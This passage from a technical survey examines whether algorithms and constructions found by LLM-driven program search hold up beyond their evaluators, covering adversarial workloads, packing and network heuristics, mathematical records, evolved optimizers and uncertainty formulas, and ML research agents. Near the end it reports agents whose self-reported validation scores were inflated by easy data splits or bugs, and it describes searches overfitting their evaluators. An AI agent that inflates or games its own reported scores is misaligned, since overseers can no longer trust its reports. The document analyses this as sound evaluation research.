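The clean final result also needs an independent check, because AIChilles was used both to select the programs and to test them. As with a reused held-out set, a program may have passed because it suits the kinds of workload that AIChilles tends to generate. A longer search with a different tool would be a fairer test, and it would cost little if run only on the final program. At the prices above, one full audit costs about $9, while auditing 100 candidates this thoroughly would cost about $900.

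### Would these inputs ever occur?

A search for the worst case may find inputs that no user will ever have. For example, 8 experts with 288 replicas would average 36 replicas each, which is an odd way to run a model. If such an input causes a crash, the bug is usually easy to fix, so there is little reason to argue about how likely the crash is. But avoiding a quality loss may mean giving up a real gain, so developers should check how often similar inputs appear in their own traces before rejecting a program for such a loss.

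Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues offer a compromise between the average and the single worst case. For each workload, they subtract the old program's cost from the new program's, then average the largest 5% of these differences. If the result is negative, the new program has a lower average cost even on the workloads where it compares least well, and therefore across all workloads too. They used this measure to guide some of their searches for batch-admission rules. The first row shows the rules from the start of this section.

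| What the search optimized | Average gain | Streams with a loss | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| Average difference, with hard streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% loss |
| Worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |
| Nothing (human-designed rule) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% gain |

Adding hard streams did not help, because the search still averaged over them, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Optimizing the worst 5% almost eliminated the losses but also reduced the average gain by more than half. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a bad stream harms the operator.

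A low average loss in a sample does not rule out rare disasters outside it. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues therefore test each final program on about 28,000 new workloads and compute an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the true average of the worst 5%. Let $C$ be the average of the worst 4.1% of the observed differences, and $M$ the largest loss that the program could suffer on any workload in the distribution. With $n=28{,}000$,

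$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}\approx0.009,\qquad U=\frac{(0.05-\varepsilon)\,C+\varepsilon M}{0.05}\approx0.82\,C+0.18\,M.$$

The program passes if $U$ is negative. Even with so many workloads, the possible loss $M$ has a weight of 18%, and someone must derive $M$ from the code because no sample can reveal it. If the new program saves 6 units on average in its worst observed cases, so that $C=-6$, it passes only if $M$ is below about 27.

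When the whole input is available in advance, the new program can also run the old heuristic and return the better of the two answers. Its answer is then never worse than the old heuristic's, so $M$ is zero, but it takes the time of both programs. A rule that must act on each item as it arrives cannot use this method, because it cannot undo earlier decisions.

Of 35 searches, 24 produced a program that passed, covering six of seven problems. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the workloads. A search for losing inputs can go beyond that distribution but doesn't show how likely a loss is, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

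Of the 49 weaknesses, 36 concern time or memory, and that number depends on the threshold factors the user chose. If every step takes equally long, OpenEvolve's placement program is 8 times slower than the original with 8 GPUs and 64 times slower with 64, so a threshold of 10 would flag it only on the larger cluster. The ratio is also the same whether running time rises from 1 to 10 milliseconds or from 1 to 10 minutes. An absolute time limit taken from the application is more meaningful, but programs need to be checked against it on new inputs too. In the study by Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, many programs for placing servers met their time limit during the search and exceeded it on held-out workloads.

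### Counterexamples for network heuristics

Losing inputs can also reveal what a search should improve. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes Robusta, a system that applies this idea to a heuristic Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the larger ones optimally.

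Suppose a network has links from A to B and from B to C, each with a capacity of 100, and a longer route from A to C with a capacity of 50. The demands are 100 from A to B, 100 from B to C and 50 from A to C. The heuristic sends the small demand through B, which leaves room for only 50 of each large demand, so the network carries 150 units. If the small demand took the longer route, the network would carry all 250.

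Robusta gets such inputs from MetaOpt, an analyzer introduced in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023). MetaOpt takes mathematical models of a heuristic and of the optimal solution and finds inputs on which the heuristic performs much worse than the optimum. For a classic packing heuristic, it also rediscovered bad inputs that had taken theorists decades to find.

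Robusta groups the bad inputs into regions where the heuristic fails in similar ways. For each region, a language model turns the differences between the heuristic's choices and the optimal ones into suggestions, which the search uses to develop a specialized heuristic. An operator can choose the one that matches the current traffic, or run several and keep the best answer. On a network of 20 nodes, the largest gap from the optimum was 0.5% of the original heuristic's gap, compared with 14% for FunSearch. The running times were about the same.

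These figures come from 1,500 held-out inputs, but MetaOpt had found its bad inputs by analyzing the original heuristic. The test shows that Robusta repaired known weaknesses, but gives little evidence about whether it introduced new ones. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues could not analyze the new programs because MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic, and the language models they tried could not write one. In a separate test on a network of 196 nodes, a heuristic developed on a smaller network reduced the largest gap only from 46% to 27%.

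MetaEase, a newer analyzer that Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues present in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, does not need a hand-written model. According to MIT EECS's *Method for stress-testing cloud computing algorithms helps avoid network failures*, it maps the decision points in the heuristic's code, picks a starting input for each kind of behaviour, and then moves towards inputs with a larger gap. An analyzer like this could test the new programs as well as the old one, although such analyses can take minutes to hours even on small problems.

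Counterexamples are most useful when a program must satisfy a strict condition, because a single violation shows that it fails. A packing rule, by contrast, can lose on one list and still be the better choice. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a search for heuristics that guide a planner towards its goal. A checker stops at the first state that violates a required property, then shows the language model that state, its heuristic value and the values of the states that can follow it. The repaired heuristics had the property on every training task and on almost all of the much harder test tasks.

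### Evolving the difficult instances

Program search can also generate the losing inputs. Each candidate is then a short program that writes an instance, and it scores high when a chosen heuristic does badly on that instance. Nikoleit (2025), in *Using LLMs To Construct Adversarial Instances in Combinatorial Optimization*, used FunSearch this way to study best-fit when the items arrive in random order. To score each list, the evaluator shuffled it 10,000 times and divided best-fit's average number of bins by the optimal number.

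The best earlier example had a ratio of 1.3. FunSearch found a list with a ratio of about 1.498, containing seven items of one size, five of another and two single items. Nikoleit noticed the repetition and simplified the list by hand into a pattern that works for any whole number $m$, with $m$ items of size $m+1$, $m+1$ items of size $m$, and bins of capacity $m(m+1)$.

For $m=6$, the list has six items of size 7 and seven items of size 6, and the capacity is 42. The six 7s fill one bin exactly, and so do the seven 6s. No mixture of the two sizes adds up to 42, so a packing with even one mixed bin needs at least three bins. Best-fit avoids mixing only if the first six items are all the same size. This happens in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders, so the average ratio is

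$$\frac{1}{2}\left(3-\frac{8}{1716}\right)\approx1.498.$$

As $m$ grows, the chance of a lucky order approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1.5. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Art of Being Difficult* that the worst possible ratio for best-fit in random order lies between 1.5 and 1.7. In this example, best-fit uses one extra bin on a list that needs only two, which does not mean that it wastes a third of its bins on long lists.

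Searching for programs gave a similar score to searching for numbers, but a much more useful result. A conventional local search, which makes small random changes to the item sizes, reached a score of 1.478 with a list of numbers that suggested no general pattern. When the starting program was a plain list of numbers, the language model mostly changed the numbers. Starting with a program that contained a loop gave better results in the long run.

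The same method could test a discovered packing rule by comparing its number of bins with best-fit's instead of the optimum. For example, c12 does badly on a long run of items of size 70. Fewer than one in $10^{17}$ random lists of ten items from 20 to 100 consist of a single repeated size, but one line of code can generate such a list. But a search that finds no bad instance is only weak evidence that none exists. When Nikoleit and colleagues tried a related clustering problem, their search did not find even the bad instances that were already known.

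## Constructions found for a single dimension

Nikoleit's bad input for best-fit began as one list of 14 items and became a family for every $m$ because a person noticed the pattern. Many mathematical results from program search are never generalized this way. The search finds a construction, an explicit object that proves a bound, for one dimension or one number of pieces. A verified object proves its bound at that size, but the record is not evidence of a method that would also do well at other sizes.

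How far a result reaches depends on what comes with it.

| What the search produced | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| an object for one size | a bound at that size | 604 balls touching a central ball in dimension 11 |
| an object for one size that a known theorem extends | bounds at infinitely many sizes, though often not the best ones | a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications |
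| a program that builds an object for every size | bounds at the sizes where someone has checked its output, and at all sizes after a general proof | small sets that contain a line in every direction |

### Records for one size

The kissing number of dimension $n$ is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is 6, because six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. Equivalently, it is the size of the largest set of unit vectors in which any two are at least 60 degrees apart, meaning their inner product is at most 1/2.

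In dimension 11, the kissing number record stood at 582 for roughly 40 years before Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592. AlphaEvolve then found 593. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents on the team's public platform, EinsteinArena, reached 604. Checking that configuration means comparing 182,106 pairs of vectors, which a computer does almost instantly. The only real difficulty is rounding, because a numerical solution may contain overlaps too small to notice. On the way to 604, one agent saw that most inner products were very close to whole numbers and rounded them to get an exact configuration.

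The 604 vectors found in dimension 11 are of little use in dimension 12. Placing them on the equator of a sphere in dimension 12 leaves room for two more at the poles, for a total of 606. The record there is 841, from an arrangement by Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun listed in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026). The search method did not carry over either. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, applied AlphaEvolve's formulation of the problem to dimension 12. The system quickly matched the record of the time, 840, but could not improve on it. The later record of 841 shows that an improvement was possible.

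The program that produces a record can be even less general than the record suggests. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each new program starts from the best object so far and tries to improve it. Georgiev and colleagues say the final result often comes from a chain of specialized programs. The last one may only be good at refining one nearly finished object, and it might do badly from a random start, even at the same size. For one problem about spreading points over a sphere, the evolved programs often contained separate cases for particular small numbers of points.

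Packing records are also separate for each number of pieces. AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings of 9, 10 and 12 unit cubes into a larger cube and improved the one for 11, reducing the side of the larger cube from 2.912 to 2.895. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten records for packing $N$ circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii, with $N$ between 101 and 114. The whole search cost $27.72 and kept the best packing for each $N$ from any program it had tried, so the ten records may come from different programs.

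Some sizes had received little attention. The old record was 5.164 for 101 circles but only 5.055 for 102, even though adding a tiny circle in a gap turns a packing of 101 into a packing of 102 with a slightly larger sum. Adding up to five tiny circles to the old packing of 101 would have beaten four of the ten records. Sander's simple starting program beat all ten before the language model had proposed anything, and the search then raised the total over all its targets by about 1%. Breaking a record is therefore weak evidence of a good method unless many people have tried to improve the record for that size.

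### When a theorem extends the record

Adding two poles to a kissing configuration is a very weak way to extend it to the next dimension. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a better one. It takes a subset $B$ of the vectors in which any two have an inner product of at most 1/3, and replaces each vector in $B$ with two copies, one tilted 30 degrees up into the new dimension and one tilted 30 degrees down. The result is a valid configuration with $|B|$ more vectors than the original, and the two poles can still be added.

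Taking every second one of the six directions in the plane as $B$ gives $6+3+2=11$ vectors in three dimensions, one short of the kissing number, 12. The same construction would need at least 236 vectors in $B$ to beat 841 from the 604 vectors in dimension 11.

Yang and colleagues' records include examples of both. In dimension 25, moving a layer of 552 points made room for one more point. In dimension 48, they enlarged one family of lines, and a general lifting argument used the larger family to set new records in every dimension from 49 to 55, with gains of 16 to 1,410 points.

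Cap sets have a simpler extension theorem. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their sum is a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. A cap set contains no such line. If $A$ is a cap set in dimension $m$ and $B$ is one in dimension $n$, then writing each point of $A$ in front of each point of $B$ gives a cap set in dimension $m+n$ with $|A|\cdot|B|$ points. If three of the combined points formed a line, their front parts would either form a line in $A$, which is impossible, or all be equal. The same holds for the back parts, so the three points would be identical.

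Repeating this with $k$ copies of a cap set of size $s$ in dimension $n$ gives $s^k$ points in dimension $kn$. The size grows by a factor of $s^{1/n}$ per dimension, and this rate determines how large the construction is in high dimensions.

| Cap set | Growth rate | Size in dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points in dimension 3 | 2.080 | 43.0 million |
| 20 points in dimension 4 | 2.115 | 64.0 million |
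| 112 points in dimension 6 | 2.196 | 157.4 million |
| 512 points in dimension 8 | 2.181 | 134.2 million |

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, a record for that dimension. It is a worse building block for higher dimensions than the much older 112-point cap set in dimension 6. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 540 points to have a higher growth rate than the 112-point set, because $112^{8/6}\approx539.9$.

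Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to raise the best known growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202, but they had it search for admissible sets instead of cap sets. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that specifies how to combine small cap sets into a very large one, more efficiently than the simple product does. The choice of what to search for therefore mattered more than the record in any one dimension.

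When an extension theorem exists, the evaluator can score the extended bound directly. Georgiev and colleagues did this for difference bases. A set of whole numbers is a difference basis for 1 to $n$ if every number from 1 to $n$ is the difference of two members. For example, $\{0,1,4,6\}$ is a difference basis for 1 to 6. If $b$ is the size of the smallest basis for 1 to $n$, the ratio $b^2/n$ converges as $n$ grows and never falls below its limit, so any single basis gives an upper bound on that limit. The four-element set gives a bound of $16/6\approx2.667$, and the previous record, with 128 elements, gave 2.657.

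AlphaEvolve could vary $n$ as well as the set, so its search was not tied to one size. It reached 2.639 only after the researchers gave it code for a classical family of difference sets.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven, though it needs more additions. The method also works when the four entries of each matrix are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications.

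A method that multiplies $n\times n$ matrices with $r$ multiplications can be applied recursively to blocks, so it also multiplies $n^k\times n^k$ matrices with $r^k$ multiplications. For $N\times N$ matrices with $N=n^k$, that is $N^{\log_n r}$ multiplications. This works only if the method does not rely on $ab=ba$, because matrix blocks do not generally commute.

| Method | Exponent | Where it works | Multiplications for size 1,024 |
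|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3 | everywhere | 1,074 million |
| 2×2 with 7 | 2.807 | everywhere | 282 million |
| 4×4 with 48 | 2.792 | where division by 2 is possible | 255 million |
| 4×4 with 47 | 2.777 | where $1+1=0$ | 229 million |

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, found the method with 47 multiplications. It works only in characteristic 2, that is, in number systems where $1+1=0$, such as arithmetic modulo 2. If it were applied to whole numbers, the result would be correct only in whether each entry is odd or even. The theorem extends this record to matrices of any size, but not to other kinds of arithmetic.

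AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm for 4x4 matrices, from May 2025, required complex numbers. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a version with only rational coefficients, which works for rational, real and complex numbers and in arithmetic modulo any odd prime. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave another rational version, whose coefficients include 1/4 and −1/4.

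A lower exponent does not guarantee a faster program at realistic sizes. Dumas counts about $10.8N^{2.792}$ operations, including additions, for the direct version of the newer method. Strassen's original method, which uses 18 additions at each step, needs about $7N^{2.807}$. By these formulas, the newer method needs fewer operations only when $N$ exceeds about 6 trillion. Dumas also gives a variant that first rewrites the matrices in another basis, which lowers the coefficient from 10.8 to 7, but similar techniques also speed up Strassen's method.

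On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the best lower bound on the exponent had been 2, and many researchers had expected 2 to be the answer. The proof also shows that multiplying $n\times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for each fixed $n$, so $4\times 4$ matrices need at least 12.

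Methods covered by the extension theorem have a stronger limit. If such a method used fewer than $n^{9/4}$ multiplications, applying it recursively would give an exponent below 9/4, which is impossible. A 4×4 method therefore needs at least 23 multiplications, because $4^{9/4}\approx22.6$, and a search that reports 22 must have found a fault in its evaluator. This limit is too far below 48 to show whether 48 can be improved.

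Fixed-size records also contributed little to progress on the exponent. By 2024, other techniques had lowered it to about 2.371, and a 4×4 method would have to use no more than 26 multiplications to match that. The algorithm that achieves 9/4 came from a theory of how the number of operations in matrix multiplication grows at very large sizes. Shpilka (2026) writes out the algorithm explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

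### Programs for every size

AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, which aims for a program that works at every size $n$, changes the search loop in three places.

1. The prompt asks for a general construction, often with a request for short, readable code.
2. The evaluator runs each program at many values of $n$ and averages the scores, after scaling them so that large sizes do not dominate.
3. The next prompt can include the objects that earlier programs built for a few small values of $n$. At those sizes, brute force can often find the best object, so the language model has good examples in which to look for a pattern.

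Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalized better when the model was given earlier solutions only for small $n$. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas.

Their clearest success concerns Kakeya sets in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim in three dimensions is to use as few of the $p^3$ points as possible. For $p=5$, there are 31 directions, and the discovered construction uses 53 of the 125 points.

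The evaluator scored each program on many large primes. When a program did well across them, the researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, and asked for a formula for the size of the set. It proved that for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the size is

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18.$$

The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. The mathematical gain was small, since an earlier construction had the same first two terms and differed only in the remainder. But the result covers infinitely many primes, so no further testing is necessary.

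The same approach was harder in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave the size only up to an error of order $p^{3/2}$, so the researchers had no exact formula to compare with the sizes they had computed. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

### Scored only on perfect squares

A program meant to work for every size can overfit to the sizes in its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an $n\times n$ grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is $n+2\sqrt n-3$, rounded up, or 2,112 for the original problem's $n=2025$. A simple arrangement uses $2n-2$ tiles, or 4,048 for the same grid.

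The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for all $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for every perfect square, but the one whose results the researchers plotted is optimal for only some other values of $n$. Just 45 of the numbers from 1 to 2,025, about 2%, are perfect squares. Testing more of them would not have helped because, as the researchers point out, the best construction for all $n$ is not quite the same as the one for squares, and the search was not rewarded for finding it.

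Another of their experiments compares the two modes on the problem of sliding $n$ thin triangles, in slightly different directions from one another, so that together they cover as little area as possible. A construction by Keich does this well when $n$ is a power of two. In search mode, AlphaEvolve found a smaller area than Keich's at fixed values of $n$ within 5 to 10 steps. In generalizer mode, its first programs did worse than Keich's construction at large $n$, even though the evaluator included both small and large values.

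The researchers then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. The new programs worked for every $n$, but the covered area jumped near powers of two. When $n$ was one more than a power of two, the program put the extra triangle far from the others. The researchers saw the jumps and asked for a fix, and the next programs reduced them. An evaluator that used only powers of two would not have detected the problem.

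### Agreement at small sizes

A construction can be valid at every size and match the record at several sizes in a row, yet still be far from the best at larger sizes. For example, consider the $2n(n-1)$ $n$-dimensional vectors in which two entries are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Each has squared length 2, and any two have an inner product of at most 1, so after scaling they form a kissing configuration in every dimension from 2 upwards.

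| Dimension | This construction | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 |
| 7 | 84 | 126 |
| 8 | 112 | 240 |
| 11 | 220 | 604 |

This program would get the highest possible score in a search that scored programs on dimensions 3, 4 and 5. It has no bug, and the formula for the size of its construction is correct for every $n$, but the guess that this construction is always the best fails in dimension 6.

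Sometimes the problem sizes that would disprove a guess are much harder to reach. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of $N$ numbers modulo a prime $p$, with $N$ close to $\sqrt p$, that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. A known construction keeps both counts to about $N^{3/2}$. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better, which looked like an improvement in the exponent.

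The researchers' analysis showed that it was an effect of the small sizes. The sets resembled an old construction for whole numbers whose counts grow roughly like $N^{2-c/\log\log N}$, where $c$ is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as $N$ grows. For example, if this formula were exact and the exponent were 1.5 at $N=31{,}600$, which corresponds to a prime of about a billion, the exponent would reach 1.6 at $N\approx10^8$ and 1.75 only at $N\approx10^{47}$. Testing primes ten times as large would hardly have changed the exponent, so the researchers had to understand the construction to see that its advantage would disappear.

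### From tested sizes to a proof

Mathematical constructions can be tested at other sizes in the same way as packing rules, but a proof can also cover every size.

1. Score several kinds of size. Include odd and even numbers, squares and non-squares, and numbers just above a power of two. If the size is a prime, include different remainders after division by 4 and 8. Look at the worst size as well as the average.
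2. Test larger sizes that neither the evaluator nor the prompt has used. Verify every object from first principles and compare its size with the best known result. If the ratio gets steadily worse, the construction is probably not the best in the long run.
3. Extract a formula from the sizes of the objects and test it on new cases. A cubic formula has four coefficients, so it will fit any four data points. The Kakeya construction has 53, 697, 1,481 and 6,833 points for $p=5$, 13, 17 and 29. The cubic through these values predicts 13,861 for $p=37$, and that is the first real test. For $p=7$ it gives 128.5, so the formula cannot hold for every prime.
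4. Prove that the object is valid at every size in the stated class, and that its size follows the formula. A claim that no better object exists needs a separate proof, usually by quite different methods. If the proof is short and uses standard results, a proof checker such as Lean may be able to confirm it.

If the fourth step fails, the general formula remains a conjecture, and a paper should list the sizes that support it so that others know where to look for a counterexample.

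## Discovered machine-learning methods on new models and datasets

A proof can establish how a construction behaves at every size, but no comparable proof shows that a new method of training neural networks will work on future models. In a search for such a method, each instance is a task consisting of a model, a dataset and a training budget, and the evaluator has to train or run the model to get a single score.

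Discovered machine-learning methods are harder to test than packing rules. Scores are noisy, because training the same model from different random starting weights gives different results. Each test also takes a lot of compute, so a search can use only a few small tasks, known as proxy tasks. The problem size that matters most is scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of training, and people usually want to use a discovered method at scales far larger than the search can test.

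### Lion and its proxy tasks

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training examples. It uses the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early search for a better optimizer. The search started from AdamW, the standard choice, and randomly changed one program statement at a time, without using a language model.

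Each proxy task took less than 20 minutes on one Google TPU chip. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, mainly because most of the others were equivalent to earlier ones. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips.

The researchers also tracked how the search's programs scored on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point the score on the larger task began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, which they call "meta-overfitting". This began about 15% of the way through the search in one run and about 90% in another. Across 50 runs, it began early in half, and the runs where it began later tended to produce programs that did better on the larger task. If the proxy gains were due to luck, the score on the larger task would normally level off, so the fall suggests that the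 search was finding changes that help small models and harm larger ones.

Chen, Liang and colleagues chose a winner by testing the best programs on successively larger tasks. Programs that beat the baseline on a task 10 times the size of the proxy advanced to one 100 times the size of the proxy. If compute grows in proportion to task size, testing 100 of 25,000 programs on the first larger task and 10 on the second adds only 8% to the compute used for the proxy runs.

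They then deleted every statement that had little or no effect. The result, Lion, keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients. For each weight $w$ with gradient $g$, it computes

$$u=\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero. Apart from this shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down.

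Lion's lead varied widely between tasks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet is an older type of image model, and the ViT models use the transformer design, as language models do.

| Model and training | Usual optimizer | Lion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.34% | 76.45% | 0.11 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.48% | 77.44% | 1.96 points |
| ViT-B/16, with strongly altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% | 0.65 points |
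| ViT-L/16, first trained on JFT-300M | 87.72% | 88.50% | 0.78 points |
| ViT-G/14, first trained on the larger JFT-3B | 90.45% | 90.71% | 0.26 points |

The models in the last two rows have less room for improvement, but Lion also removes a smaller share of their errors, about 6% for ViT-L and 3% for the much larger ViT-G. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, predicted text no better with Lion than with the usual optimizer, although they did slightly better on a set of language tasks. Lion also probably has no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples.

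Still, Lion transferred better than PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from earlier automated searches. On a smaller ViT, those two reached about 77.4%, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion.

These comparisons depend on tuning. Lion typically needs a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's, so replacing AdamW with Lion without changing the settings would make Lion look worse than it is. Chen, Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\lambda$ separately for each optimizer. For language tasks, they also changed the constants 0.9 and 0.99 that the search had found.

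### Uncertainty formulas evolved on one dataset

Some discovered methods need no training, so testing them takes less computation. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) searched for formulas that detect false statements by a language model. Each formula takes the model's internal data, such as the probability it assigns to each word, and returns a measure of uncertainty. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random false claim gets a higher uncertainty than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5.

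They ran 30 searches, most with 500 rounds of two candidates, and scored every candidate on one dataset, PopQA. They then tested a shortlist on new PopQA claims and on eight other datasets. The best evolved formulas were significantly better than the strongest existing formula, Sequence Probability, on six of the nine datasets and tied with it on one.

The formula with the best test results scored 0.84 on the PopQA claims used in the search and 0.83 on new ones, so luck on the scoring examples added little to its score. But Seleznyov and colleagues chose this formula by ranking 30 finalists on the test data, which inflates its result. They suggest using the 15th-ranked formula for a more realistic estimate of what a user would get. Its average AUC over the nine test sets is about 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the top formula.

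Contrary to expectation, the complex formulas did not overfit. The prompt set a limit of three features, meaning quantities computed from the model's output. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b stayed within the limit, while Anthropic's Claude models exceeded it, usually combining 10 to 30 features. The Claude formulas did better on the new datasets, and the best one had 36 features. This is evidence against rejecting a formula because it is long, but different language models wrote the short and long formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

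Seleznyov and colleagues also compared program length with performance within each search. Longer programs had consistently higher AUC on new PopQA claims only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote them. Programs written by the newer Opus 4.6 showed no such pattern. These correlations come from the dataset that guided the search, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other datasets.

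The researchers also kept the features of two evolved formulas, fitted new weights to PopQA by logistic regression, and concluded that the evolved weights transfer slightly better than the new ones. This claim is weaker than it looks. On the eight other datasets, the evolved weights are ahead by less than 0.01 on average for the top formula, and behind by less than 0.01 for the 15th. Choosing the top formula by its test ranking also favours its evolved weights.

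The formulas transferred less well to a new task than to a new dataset. The new task was selective prediction, which uses an uncertainty measure to decide which of a model's answers, including summaries and translations, to withhold. Sequence Probability scored 54.4 on average, where 100 is ideal and 0 is random. The formulas that Claude evolved for checking claims scored 53.7 to 54.5, and those that gpt-oss-120b evolved scored 50.4 to 54.4. Formulas from new searches on two of the selective-prediction datasets roughly matched the best existing methods. All the experiments used internal data from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the formulas are untested on other models.

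### Benchmarks with separate discovery and test tasks

Many benchmarks for AI research agents test an algorithm on the same datasets the agent used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a task generator that uses different datasets for development and testing. For example, an agent might design a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) using two simulated environments, the robot Ant and the video game Freeway. DiscoGen then trains new models with that loss in two others, Pusher and Craftax. It creates the test code only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read it.

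DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but far fewer substantially different problems, because the total counts combinations of datasets, editable parts of the program and other settings. About 98% of the tasks are in multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of its 14 domains.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models from 2025 on DiscoBench, a fixed selection of these tasks. They used Elo ratings to compare the models' algorithms with standard human-designed ones. A larger gap in Elo ratings means the higher-rated algorithm is expected to win more often.

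| Source of the algorithm | Runs with a valid result | Rating on discovery datasets | Rating on test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | not applicable | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

The ratings of DeepSeek's algorithms correspond to winning about 36% of comparisons with the standard algorithms on the discovery datasets and 30% on the test datasets. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting in such changes. The evidence is modest, because the ratings of GPT-OSS's algorithms were higher on the test datasets than on the discovery datasets.

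Many failures occurred simply because agents had hard-coded the dimensions of the discovery data, so their programs crashed when a new dataset had images or observations of a different shape. Running each candidate briefly on data with other dimensions would catch this before any long training run.

A prompt for a research agent can also overfit to the tasks used to tune it. In another experiment, a language model revised such a prompt 30 times. In domains not used for tuning, the agent's algorithms had a test rating of 983 when every revision used the same task and 1024 when each used a different one. Performance on the discovery datasets did not improve steadily with the number of tasks, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit of using more tasks.

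### The validation-test gap of research agents

A research agent can also search for the best model for a single dataset. MLE-bench measures this with past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website. The agent compares its attempts on validation data, then submits one for scoring on hidden test data. Both sets come from the same competition, so most of the gap between the scores should come from luck or faulty measurement.

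*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can choose this way in practice, but the difference shows how much performance the agents lost by relying on validation scores.

In such systems, each agent typically splits the data itself and reports its own score. An attempt may then win because its split was easy or because a bug gave it a perfect score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced this practice with a fixed procedure.

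1. Reserve 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission, with the same division for every attempt.
2. Hide the labels of the two smaller parts from the agents.
3. Run every submission in a separate program that returns only its score.

They tested their system with and without this procedure on 30 competitions. With self-reported scores, it averaged the 57th percentile on the human leaderboards after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. With the fixed procedure, it averaged the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

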